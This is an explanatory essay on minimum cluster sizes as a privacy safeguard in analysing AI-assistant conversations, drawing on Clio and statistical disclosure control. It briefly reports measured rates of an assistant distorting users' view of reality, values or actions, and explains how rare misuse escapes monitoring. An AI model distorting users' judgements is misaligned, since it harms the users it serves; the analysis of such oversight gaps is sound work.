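# Minimum Cluster Sizes as a Privacy Safeguard in the Analysis of AI Conversations

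## How a minimum cluster size works in conversation analytics

A company that runs an AI assistant has good reasons to learn what people use it for, where it fails them, and whether some of them use it to do harm. The evidence is in users' conversations, which also contain their medical worries, legal troubles and employers' plans. Conversation analytics is one way to study this evidence without having staff read the conversations. Software sorts a large sample of conversations into groups by topic or some other trait, and shows staff only a name, a short description and a count for each group. A minimum cluster size is a rule that withholds any group with too few conversations or too few users, because the description of a very small group may identify one person.

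Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude assistant, provides a well-documented example. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described a system of the same name that they built to learn how people use Claude without anyone having to read raw conversations. They did this mainly for privacy, but also because the reading is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and no team could keep up with millions of messages a day. Clio still runs, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) calls it by its new name, Anthropic Insights.

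### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and answers the same set of questions, called facets, about each one. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns in the conversation. For others, a language model reads the transcript and writes the answer. For the facet "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", the model writes a summary of at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out all proper nouns, including names and places.

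Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asked why their crew in a Roblox game called Jailbreak would want to play ranked three-a-side matches when the top crews are online. Clio reduced this to a sentence about a crew that might want ranked matches against top crews. The sentence still names the game, despite the prompt's instruction to omit such details. That is harmless here, but it suggests that language models don't reliably follow such instructions.

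Next, an embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for summaries that have similar meanings. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so conversations on related topics are near each other. The k-means algorithm then divides the points into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly.

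The operator chooses k, the number of clusters, which affects how many clusters fall below the minimum size. With 100,000 conversations and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 100 conversations. With 4,000 clusters, the average falls to 25, and if the minimum is 50, at most half of the clusters can reach it. In Clio, k can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster.

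A second model then receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster, along with 50 from just outside it for contrast, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. According to the prompt, the name should reflect most of the summaries "rather than reflecting only one or two". Facets with a fixed set of answers, such as language, need no description, and the software tallies the answers.

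Finally, Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, and then groups those again, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down. The Roblox conversation went into "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which belongs to "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies". That cluster belongs to the top-level cluster "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", whose name gives no hint of Roblox.

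### Where the minimum acts

Clio has four layers of privacy protection along this pipeline. The first is the instruction to omit private details from each conversation's summary. The minimums come second, once the clusters exist. The third is a similar instruction to the model that describes the clusters. The fourth is an auditor, a model that scores each cluster's name and description from 1 (identifies an individual or a handful of people) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes the clusters that contain private information before an analyst sees them.

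The minimums are the only one of the four layers that does not depend on a language model's judgement. They are a count, which is easy to check and gives the same result every time, but a count does not take into account what the text says. If sixty people discuss the same private individual by name, their cluster will clear a minimum of fifty, and only the layers that deal with text can keep the name out. Tamkin and colleagues use the auditor to find cluster names and descriptions that are too specific even though their clusters have met the minimums. The auditor, in turn, cannot detect from a bland description that a single account supplied everything behind it.

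Tamkin and colleagues relied on overlapping layers and tests because they judged two stricter methods difficult to apply to written descriptions. The first is k-anonymity, under which every record in a release shares its identifying attributes with at least k−1 others (a different k from the number of clusters). The second is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the output. They also defined private information broadly, to cover anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Anthropic switches off the minimums and the auditor for restricted safety runs, whose results only a few authorised staff may see.

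### Why there are two minimums

Clio requires each cluster to meet both a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the blog post that announced the system, describes the threshold less precisely, as one for "unique users or conversations". The paper clearly requires both, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the software drops any cluster that falls short on either. Neither the paper nor the appendix gives the numbers.

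Suppose, then, that an operator sets the minimums at 50 conversations and 5 accounts, and that a run produces these three clusters (all invented):

| Cluster | Conversations | Accounts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan vegetable beds for small gardens | 320 | 290 | Reported |
| Repair antique mechanical clocks | 12 | 11 | Withheld: too few conversations |
| Draft letters in a dispute over a shared driveway | 500 | 1 | Withheld: too few accounts |

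The clock cluster has more than twice the accounts it needs but still fails. Its topic is probably harmless, but the rule applies regardless of topic. The driveway cluster shows why the second minimum is needed. It has the most conversations of the three and would pass easily on that count alone, but its description would summarise one person's quarrel with a neighbour, who might well recognise it.

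The account minimum deals with the worse case, but a conversation minimum also filters out rare topics. Anthropic's stated reason is that low-frequency topics "might be specific to individuals". The conversation minimum only makes a difference if it is higher than the account minimum, because every account in a cluster contributes at least one conversation. It probably also makes cluster descriptions less specific. A model that has to cover twelve summaries in two sentences can stay close to the details of each, but with several hundred it has to generalise.

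Requiring a minimum number of both conversations and accounts still leaves gaps. A cluster of 50 conversations from 5 accounts passes even if one account wrote 46 of them. One person with five accounts can also meet an account minimum of five, and Clio has detected coordinated networks of automated accounts.

### What happens to a cluster that fails

The simplest way to handle a cluster below the minimum size is to drop it. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio discards clusters that come from only one or a few accounts, so these clusters do not appear in the results.

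Anthropic says it also merges clusters that are individually too small, and that some of its published clusters therefore cover distinct activities. Health agencies do much the same with small numbers in their tables. Oregon Public Health Division's *Guidelines for Reporting Small Numbers to Protect Confidentiality* (2015) tell staff to aggregate first if they can, and to suppress only what remains too small. The clock repairers might be merged into a cluster on restoring old household objects, which would keep them in the totals but no longer show that they were repairing clocks.

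Merging suits a cluster that has too few conversations, but it is riskier for one that has too few accounts. If the 500 driveway conversations, all from one account, were merged with a cluster of 200 conversations from 180 other accounts about quarrels between neighbours, the result would have 700 conversations from 181 accounts. It would pass both minimums even though one person wrote 71% of the conversations. If a model then described the merged cluster from 50 random summaries, about 36 of them would come from that person.

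An operator can also combine the clusters that fall below the minimum into a line marked "other". Unlike dropping them silently, this tells readers how many conversations the rule withheld (512 in the example), though not what they were about.

The minimums also apply to groups within a cluster. If an analyst splits the vegetable gardeners by language and only three of the 290 accounts wrote in Icelandic, that group is too small to show, even though the whole cluster is large enough. Anthropic suppresses any such group with fewer users than its minimum.

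### The harms the rule is meant to prevent

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says the minimums and automated checks are meant to keep results from revealing information about individuals or small groups of customers. The 2026 appendix more precisely distinguishes four harms. Identity linkage means connecting a particular person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it, for instance by showing that a named person asked about their bankruptcy. Attribute disclosure means learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if it is not stated in the data. Small-group disclosure means attributing a fact to the members of a recognisable group, and the appendix gives the example of a local religious congregation. Organisational disclosure means linking a recognisable organisation to something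 it has not made public, such as a product plan. Anthropic treats this last harm as a matter of commercial confidentiality but still guards against it.

The driveway cluster shows how one of the first two can lead to the other. A neighbour who reads the description and recognises the dispute has linked a person to their conversations. If the neighbour also reads there that the letter-writer is too ill to attend a hearing, they have learned a medical fact too. An account minimum makes this less likely because the description must cover several accounts, and details that fit only one tend to be left out.

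The account minimum is weaker against the other two harms. Five members of one congregation, or five employees of a fifteen-person firm, can meet a minimum of five accounts, and keeping the group unrecognisable then depends on the summarising prompts and the auditor.

Anthropic does not count every inference as a harm. For example, millions of people are looking for a job, so learning that some Claude users are doing so exposes none of them. Anthropic also does not name a group size at which harm begins, because that depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship, but a single fixed minimum has to treat both clusters the same way.

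### The rule's origin in official statistics

Statistical agencies faced the same problem with printed tables. A table of a county's residents by age and income has a cell for people aged 35 to 39 who earn between $40,000 and $49,999. If a finer breakdown leaves one person in a cell, anyone who knows that person's age and address can read off their income. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a guide for United States agencies, states that a respondent's data should appear only in an aggregate with enough other respondents to prevent attribute disclosure. Agencies call it suppression when they withhold a cell that fails this test. According to its own timeline of methods (2020), the U.S. Census Bureau ended publication for small areas in 1930 and began suppressing whole tables in 1970.

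Both of Clio's minimums have precedents. A later edition of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's guide describes how the US farm census withholds amounts, such as sales, from any cell with fewer than three farms. This minimum applies to the number of farms regardless of the amount, just as an account minimum ignores how many conversations each account produced. The farm census also applies a "p-percent rule", which withholds a total if it would let someone estimate one contributor's figure too closely, as can happen when one large farm outweighs several small ones. Clio's minimums, as published, include no similar rule for a cluster in which one account wrote 46 of the 50 conversations. Scotland has also used a double minimum. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* gives the example of 20 households and 50 residents for the smallest areas in some census results.

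Custom has always played a large part in setting these minimums. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics has used a rule for census results that suppresses counts below ten and rounds the rest to the nearest five. According to Ritchie (2022), a data laboratory at that office chose ten as the minimum for researchers' results at a time when the usual statistical minimum was three. It chose ten because the risk seemed to fall quickly above five or six and ten looked very safe. Some fifteen years later, ten appeared to be the most common choice worldwide for research outputs, but Ritchie found "still no statistical case" for it.

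Minimum sizes work somewhat differently for clusters of conversations than for cells in census tables. A statistician defines a table's cells beforehand, and a label such as "aged 35 to 39" reveals nothing private. Clusters and their descriptions are both derived from the data, so a label can itself reveal private information. Withholding small groups also has different consequences. A missing cell in a farm table inconveniences economists, but AI companies also use conversation analytics to look for misuse, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio "is not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". If the minimum is higher than twelve, a cluster of twelve conversations about making a nerve agent is withheld just as twelve about antique clocks would be.

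## What a minimum protects in theory, and where the protection fails

Statistical agencies set their minimums largely by custom, but Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, gave an exact form to the intuition behind them, that a person is hard to pick out of a group. The paper covers tables with one row per person, such as hospital records. Removing the names from such a table can still leave people identifiable. Using 1990 census data, Sweeney had estimated that 87% of people in the United States were probably unique on ZIP code, sex and date of birth alone. The commission that insured Massachusetts state employees had shared medical records of about 135,000 of them, believing the records were anonymous. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men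 lived in his ZIP code.

Attributes like these, which also appear in outside sources and can together single someone out, form what Sweeney calls a quasi-identifier. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs in at least k rows. Here are six of the eleven rows in her example, where k is 2 and an asterisk replaces the last digit of the ZIP code:

| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
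|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath |
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| White | 1967 | m | 0213* | chest pain |
| White | 1967 | m | 0213* | chest pain |

Someone who looks for a black man born in 1965 with a ZIP code beginning 0214 finds two rows and cannot tell which one belongs to the man. In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) state that a person who knows only the quasi-identifier values cannot pick out the right record with confidence greater than 1/k.

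The protection assumes that each row belongs to a different person and that whoever releases the table knows which columns an outsider could match against other sources. Even then, Sweeney writes, it does not guarantee that nobody can be identified, because there may be other ways to infer who someone is.

### Why fifty conversations are not fifty anonymous people

A cluster of 50 conversations meets neither of k-anonymity's assumptions, that each row belongs to a different person and that the identifying columns are known in advance. One person can write several of the conversations, though an account minimum mostly corrects this. The second problem is harder to fix. A hospital can check which of its table's few columns are also on the voter list, but no operator can list in advance every detail that might identify someone in a conversation, such as an employer, an unusual pet or the date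 of a car accident. The conversations in a cluster are also only similar, whereas the rows in a k-anonymous group are identical on the quasi-identifier.

The cluster's description can therefore include a detail that appears in only one conversation. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of three conversations about Python, one of which includes the user's email address. A summary that quotes representative examples reproduces the address. The same could happen with 50 conversations or 5,000. In Sweeney's terms, the description would contain an identifying value that occurs once, regardless of the cluster's size. Mehta used a minimum of 25 conversations and describes it as a heuristic for reducing risk. It is not a formal bound, and it does not guarantee 25 different users.

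A larger minimum reduces the risk to each person by making it less likely that the model describing the cluster will receive a summary of their conversation. Clio gives this model a random sample of 50 summaries, which covers every conversation in a cluster of 50 but gives each conversation in a cluster of 500 only a one-in-ten chance of being included. The risk never reaches zero, and at either size the model still receives details from 50 conversations.

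According to Tamkin and colleagues, rich descriptions made formal privacy guarantees hard to apply to Clio, so later researchers have sought such guarantees by giving the model that writes the descriptions less information. *Urania* (2025) claims formal differential privacy for summaries of conversations. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) includes a similar method, in which the model receives only selected keywords and a noisy cluster size.

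### When every member shares the secret

In the table above, both black women born in 1965 have hypertension. Nobody can tell their rows apart, but anyone who knows that a woman of this description is in the table can still learn her diagnosis. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity*, which first appeared in 2006. In their example, Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to hospital. The hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table of its patients, and Bob's age and ZIP code match four rows. All four patients have cancer, so Alice learns that Bob does too.

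"l-Diversity: Privacy Beyond k-Anonymity" also estimates how often everyone in a group would share a diagnosis by chance. Suppose a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and three diagnoses that are equally common and unrelated to the quasi-identifier. On average, all five members would share a diagnosis in one group out of 81, or about 148 of the 12,000 groups, which would reveal the diagnoses of about 740 people. Under the same assumptions, groups of ten almost remove the problem. Only one group in 19,683 would be uniform, so with 6,000 groups the expected number of people exposed is about three.

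A larger minimum works very well against homogeneity when the sensitive fact is unrelated to how the groups were formed. In conversation analytics, the two are usually closely related because the software groups conversations by topic.

Suppose a run reports a cluster named "Draft appeals for nursing students dismissed after a failed drug test", with 60 conversations from 58 accounts, and no other cluster about nursing students' appeals. A classmate who knows that a student used the assistant to write her appeal then has good reason to think the student failed a drug test. The reason would be just as good if the cluster held 600 conversations. A larger minimum would help only if it forced the operator to merge this cluster with others, such as one about appeals over failed exams.

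The classmate could still be wrong, because the student's conversation might not be in the sample, or might be in a cluster that was too small to report. The hospital table is different. Machanavajjhala and colleagues point out that people can often easily tell that someone is in a table, as with the Massachusetts data, which covered state employees. Knowing that one person's conversation is in a random sample of millions is much harder. But the sampling creates that uncertainty, and the minimum doesn't add to it.

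Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a fix called ℓ-diversity, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. Suppose the operator merges the nursing appeals into one cluster in which a third of the students failed a drug test, a third failed their exams and a third missed too many classes. The classmate then has a one-in-three chance of guessing why the student was appealing. If she also knows that the student passed her exams, the chance rises to one in two. In general, an attacker needs ℓ−1 such facts to narrow the possibilities to one value. No release can protect against unlimited background knowledge, because what it reveals may be the one fact an attacker was missing.

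There are several ways to define "well-represented". Simply counting distinct values is weak, since one of them could account for nearly the whole group. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p is the share of the group with each value, the rule requires

−Σ p log p ≥ log ℓ

In the repaired hospital table, Bob's group contains one patient with heart disease, one with a viral infection and two with cancer. The group has three distinct diagnoses, but its score under the entropy rule is only 2.8 because cancer is twice as common as either of the others. Alice can no longer be sure that Bob has cancer, though without other knowledge she would still put the chance at one in two.

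Li and colleagues found that ℓ-diversity is also inadequate. They imagine 10,000 test results for a virus, of which 1% are positive. A group with 49 positive results and one negative is exactly as diverse as a group with one positive and 49 negative, yet someone known to be in the first group has a 98% chance of being positive. Different values can also have similar meanings. A group whose three members have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer has three different diagnoses, but it still reveals that each member has a stomach problem. Clusters of conversations are likely to have this weakness routinely, because embeddings group texts by meaning.

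Li and colleagues propose t-closeness, which requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute within each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. They measure this distance so that a shift between similar values counts for less than a shift between very different ones. A reader may learn anything about the population as a whole, but can learn little more about someone by finding out which group they are in. They accept that this makes the data less useful, since it hides how the sensitive attribute varies with the others.

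If one conversation in a thousand overall concerns a failed drug test, and every conversation in the nursing cluster does, the two distributions are 0.999 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A t-closeness threshold strict enough to protect the student would rule out nearly every informative cluster. Analysts want clusters because their members differ from everyone else, so an operator can reduce the homogeneity problem by broadening topics but can't remove it.

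### Recovering a hidden count by subtraction

Minimums also apply to the counts within a cluster, but a reader can sometimes work out a withheld count by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic's August 2026 threat model, a cluster has 100 conversations, and a facet sorts each one by how frustrated the user was. The published table reports 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium" and omits the third category because it is too small, but the one remaining conversation must have been "high".

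Anthropic treats a recovered count as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the four harms the company recognizes. The company says it took the same position in its earlier public releases.

There is a reasonable case for this. A reader who does the subtraction learns that one user in a group of 100 conversations was very frustrated, but not who, and annoyance with a chatbot is hardly sensitive. The case is weaker if the facet records whether users mentioned self-harm and the group's members know each other. This approach also makes the original suppression nearly pointless, because removing a number from the table protects nobody if readers can work it out.

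The standard remedy is complementary suppression, which means withholding further numbers so that nobody can calculate the first one. Sweeney describes the principle in her account of earlier work on databases: suppression covers sensitive information and also any information from which someone could infer it. This quickly becomes expensive. Suppose the operator publishes Anthropic's example alongside a second, invented cluster, with totals:

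| Cluster | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 29 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Both | 190 | 89 | 21 | 300 |

If the operator hides only the 1, a reader can work it out from cluster A's total. If the operator hides the 29 as well, the reader can learn from that row only that the two missing numbers add up to 30. But the "medium" column still has a total of 89, so the reader can subtract cluster B's 60 to get 29, then subtract 29 from 30 to get the 1. The operator therefore also has to hide the 60 and the 20, withholding four of the six counts in the body of the table to protect one conversation. A reader can then work out only that cluster A's "high" count is between 0 and 21.

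A larger minimum does not prevent subtraction when only one category is missing, but it can help by accident if it forces the operator to hide a second category. If every conversation in cluster A came from a different user and the minimum were 30 users, the operator would have to hide the 29 as well as the 1, and the reader could learn only their sum from that row. Rounded percentages also help when clusters are large. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, figures of 70% and 29% could leave anywhere from 0 to 20 conversations in the missing category, whereas in a cluster of 100 the same figures are exact.

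The problem mainly affects facets with a fixed list of answers, because it depends on the reader knowing which category is missing. For clusters by topic, subtracting the published counts from the sample size gives the total number of withheld conversations, but not their topics or how many small clusters they came from.

### Comparing two releases

Two tables can each meet the minimum and still expose one person when a reader compares them. Suppose an operator reports a cluster of 64 accounts about living with epilepsy, and says that the users of 12 of them mentioned driving despite recent seizures. A month later it publishes figures for the same sample, excluding subscribers to its most expensive plan. The cluster now has 63 accounts, and 11 mention driving. All four numbers are above a minimum of five accounts. But a reader who subtracts one table from the other can tell that exactly one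 subscriber to that plan is in the cluster, and that this person mentioned driving despite recent seizures. Someone who knows a person with epilepsy on that plan could make a good guess at who it is.

This is differencing, and raising the minimum does almost nothing to prevent it. The same comparison works with counts of 10,064 and 10,063 accounts. A larger minimum helps only if it happens to remove one of the counts being compared, such as the 11.

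Sweeney shows that releases without any counts have the same weakness. In her example, a data holder publishes two versions of one medical table, both 2-anonymous. The first gives one woman's birth year and sex but replaces her race with "person" and hides the last digit of her ZIP code. The second gives her race and full ZIP code but only the decade of her birth, and it omits her sex. In each version, two other patients share these values. But both versions also list her medical problem, hypertension, and she is the only patient who has it. A reader can therefore match her two rows and recover a combination that no other patient has: white, female, born in 1965, ZIP code 02139.

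The same thing can happen over time, when a data holder adds new records and anonymises the table again without considering the earlier version. Sweeney suggests that the holder either build each new release from the previous one, so that no value becomes more specific than it was, or treat everything already released as part of the quasi-identifier. With either remedy, an operator of conversation analytics has to keep track of every table it has published from a sample, including those that seemed harmless on their own.

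Anthropic avoids most of the problem by giving each outside study its own random sample and time window, and for that reason it considers combining studies an ineffective way to identify people. If a topic would appear in about 64 conversations in a typical sample, the counts from two independent samples will commonly differ by about 11 through chance alone, so a difference of one carries no information about anybody. Anthropic says it would reconsider its view if it ever ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time.

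Clustering by topic adds some protection even when the sample stays the same. Anthropic tells researchers that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a conversation missing from a cluster may only have moved to another. Facets with fixed answers vary less between runs, which makes them easier to compare. Operators cannot rely on the instability of topic clusters as a safeguard, because nobody chooses how large it is or whom it protects.

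### False members

A minimum of 50 hides a person among 49 others only if the reader knows nothing about those 49. If a group has n members and the reader can rule out m of them, n − m candidates remain. Machanavajjhala and colleagues note that an attacker may know everything about some of the people in a table, and may well be in it herself. She can rule out each person whose record she knows.

A cluster can count the same person twice without anyone intending to deceive, for example when someone has separate accounts for home and work. If a network of automated accounts produced a cluster and one real user's conversation fell into it, the published count would make that user appear to be one of many people.

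An attacker can also add false members deliberately. With the earlier example's minimums of 50 conversations and 5 accounts, the attacker opens four accounts and uses them to write 49 conversations about a rare illness, in wording close to what the target would probably use. On their own, these conversations fall short of both minimums, so the operator withholds the cluster. If the target's single conversation joins them, the cluster has exactly 50 conversations from five accounts, and the operator publishes it. The attacker then learns that somebody else asked about the illness, and the published description covers at most one genuine conversation. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a similar attack on a local copy of Clio, planting one conversation fewer than the minimum.

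A larger minimum makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. With minimums of 500 conversations and 50 accounts, the attacker needs 499 conversations from 49 accounts. Getting the accounts is probably harder, since software can write any number of conversations but an operator can make it hard to open accounts in bulk. A larger minimum is more useful when one person has several accounts for innocent reasons. Three accounts belonging to the same person matter a great deal in a group of five accounts but very little in a group of fifty.

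Random sampling makes the attack less precise. If an operator analyses one conversation in a hundred, the attacker must write about 4,900 to expect 49 in the sample, and the actual number will typically be between 42 and 56. The target's conversation also has only a 1% chance of being included. The attacker can write more to be sure of passing the minimum, but then the cluster appears whether or not the target is in it, and the attack depends on what the cluster's description reveals. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward.

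### What a minimum achieves against a reader with only the table

A minimum gives some protection against most readers of a published analysis, who have planted nothing in it and have no second version to compare it with. Most simply, it removes cases like the driveway dispute, which a neighbour could recognise without any attack. Even an account minimum of two is enough for that.

Something like Sweeney's guarantee applies to clusters that meet the minimum, provided the description contains nothing that points to one member. Suppose a reader knows that a certain person is among the accounts in a cluster, and the table reveals that one of those accounts has some sensitive trait. The chance that it is this person's account is one in five if the cluster has five accounts, and one in fifty if it has fifty. A larger account minimum therefore reduces this risk proportionally, which it does not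 do for any of the attacks above.

In practice, the user's odds are usually better than this, because the reader seldom knows who is in the sample. If an operator analyses one conversation in a hundred, a cluster of five accounts with one conversation each represents roughly 500 similar conversations. Anyone who had one of those conversations might be among the five, so the reader faces a large set of candidates, most of them unknown.

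These odds also assume that each account is equally likely to be the source of whatever the table reveals. If 46 of a cluster's 50 conversations came from one account, a detail taken from a random conversation has a 92% chance of being about that user, even though the cluster has five accounts. Raising the minimums to 500 conversations and 50 accounts does not solve this, since 451 of the 500 could still come from one account. A cap on each account's share of a cluster, in the spirit of the farm census's p-percent rule, would address this problem more directly.

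## The arithmetic of how a minimum hides rare behaviour

Minimums protect users by keeping small groups out of the results, but some of the behaviour that operators most want to find occurs only in small groups. If people have 10 million conversations a day with an assistant, something that happens in one conversation in 100,000 still happens about 100 times a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that, at this scale of use, model behaviour that developers never observed in testing is likely to become prominent after release.

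### How common a behaviour must be to appear

Suppose an operator samples n conversations, and a share p of all conversations show some behaviour. The sample will contain np of them on average. The actual number varies by chance, and for small p it closely follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the operator reports a cluster only when it has at least T conversations, the chance that the behaviour appears in the results is

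P(reported) = 1 − Σ e^(−np) (np)^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

This assumes that the conversations are independent, that they all fall into one cluster of their own, and that they come from enough accounts to meet any account minimum. These assumptions will often be false for real data, usually in ways that make the behaviour harder to see.

With the illustrative minimum from the earlier examples, T = 50, a cluster with an expected count of 50 would fall short by chance in nearly half of all samples. The expected count has to be about 62 for the cluster to have a 95% chance of being reported. At an expected count of 39, the chance is only 5%.

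Without a minimum, the sample only has to contain one case. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains no cases is e^(−np), so an expected count of 3 gives a 95% chance of at least one. The minimum therefore multiplies the necessary sample by about 21, from 300,000 conversations to about 6.2 million for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100,000.

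The same calculation for other minimums, always with a 95% chance of success, gives these figures:

| Conversation minimum | Expected count needed | Sample needed at 1 in 100,000 | Rarest behaviour a sample of 250,000 would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one case is enough) | 3.0 | 300,000 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 1.6 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| 25 | 33.8 | 3.4 million | 1 in 7,400 |
| 50 | 62.2 | 6.2 million | 1 in 4,000 |
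| 100 | 117 | 11.7 million | 1 in 2,100 |
| 500 | 537 | 54 million | 1 in 470 |

A sample of 250,000 conversations is realistic, since Anthropic used roughly that many for each of three outside research groups in 2026. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in such a sample, but practically no chance of appearing 50 times.

Finding rare categories takes a large sample, even when one case is enough to count a category as found. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs of AI agents into broad categories and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the specific labels on average, and even samples of 2,000 occasionally missed a label.

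An operator can compensate for a minimum by using a larger sample. Tamkin and colleagues used one million conversations to study general use of Claude and about 2.3 million to compare languages. With a minimum of 50, behaviours as rare as 1 in 16,000 conversations would probably appear in the results from the first sample, and behaviours as rare as 1 in 37,000 in those from the second. Larger samples are also fairly cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 6.2 million would have cost about $3,000 at 2024 prices, though longer conversations or more facets would raise that.

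### What an empty result means

Because of the minimum, an operator can also conclude less when no worrying cluster appears. For the equivalent problem in clinical trials, drug-safety researchers use what *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the "rule of 3". If none of n patients had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. By the same reasoning, *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* says that ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 to 5,000 patients, for 95% to 99% confidence.

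With a minimum of 50, the limit becomes about 62/n. An operator who samples 250,000 conversations and sees no cluster for a behaviour can conclude only that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 4,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, the behaviour could still occur in nearly 2,500 of them. Even this conclusion assumes that the behaviour would form its own cluster if it appeared often enough in the sample. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

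Some harms that Anthropic has measured are close to this limit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' view of reality or lead them to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The Decoder reports severe potential in 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

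A sample of 250,000 would contain about 192, 119 and 42 such conversations respectively. If each form had its own cluster and the minimum were 50, the operator would almost certainly see the first two but would have about an 11% chance of seeing the third. In practice these conversations would probably be scattered across clusters, because an assistant can distort someone's view of reality while discussing their health, marriage or investments. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the behaviours beforehand and looking for them directly.

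Anthropic tells researchers that variation in how Claude words its summaries can also split one topic across several clusters. If a behaviour falls in a single cluster, an expected total of 62 conversations gives a 95% chance that the cluster reaches 50. If it is divided evenly between two clusters, the expected total must be about 110 for the same chance that at least one reaches 50. With four clusters, it must be about 200.

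### Why one persistent user never appears

With a large enough sample, a rare behaviour can meet any minimum number of conversations, but it cannot meet a minimum of two or more accounts if only one account shows it. That user's conversations count as one account whether the sample contains 5 of them or 5,000, so under a five-account minimum the behaviour has no chance of being reported.

Suppose 60 people each ask once how a certain toxin affects the body, and one other person returns 500 times in a month to work on producing it. With minimums of 50 conversations and 5 accounts, the operator would report a cluster for the 60 people and withhold one for the single user, who is probably more dangerous. With only the conversation minimum, the operator could still report the single user's cluster if the sample included at least 50 of the 500 conversations.

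The rule is working as intended here. Anthropic requires each insight it shares to represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs", and one person's project cannot do so. The same rule that hides the toxin maker protected the driveway letter-writer, and an operator cannot distinguish them by counting accounts. Lowering the account minimum would reveal a single user only if the operator lowered it to one, which would abolish it. To find such a user, an operator has to look at accounts individually or run the analysis without the minimums, as Anthropic does in its restricted safety runs.

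### Absorption into ordinary clusters

Dangerous conversations may also never form a cluster of their own. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a small group can end up in a large cluster on a neighbouring topic. That cluster easily meets both minimums, and the operator reports it under a description that doesn't mention the small group. Lowering the minimum doesn't fix this absorption, because the operator has not withheld anything.

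K-means is likely to absorb a small group of conversations into a larger cluster because it places centres to reduce the total squared distance from each conversation to its cluster's centre. Suppose that 10 dangerous conversations lie at distance d from the centre of a cluster of 1,000 ordinary ones, and that the algorithm has one more centre to place. Placing it in the dangerous group reduces the total by about 10d². Using it to split the ordinary conversations reduces the total by 1,000s², where s² is the average reduction per conversation. Separating the dangerous group therefore reduces the total more only if d is more than ten times s.

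K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size even when the true groups differ greatly, which *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls the "uniform effect". *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, explains that the centres of small clusters gradually move into the regions occupied by large ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can group rare, outlier topics poorly.

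Using more clusters can help reveal rare behaviour. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with one large group and two small ones. K-means failed to recover the groups with three clusters, but with six it found both small groups and split the large one into four. A cluster of 10 dangerous conversations separated this way would still fall below a minimum of 50. An operator of conversation analytics would then withhold it, or merge it with other small clusters, as Anthropic sometimes does, which can hide the conversations again.

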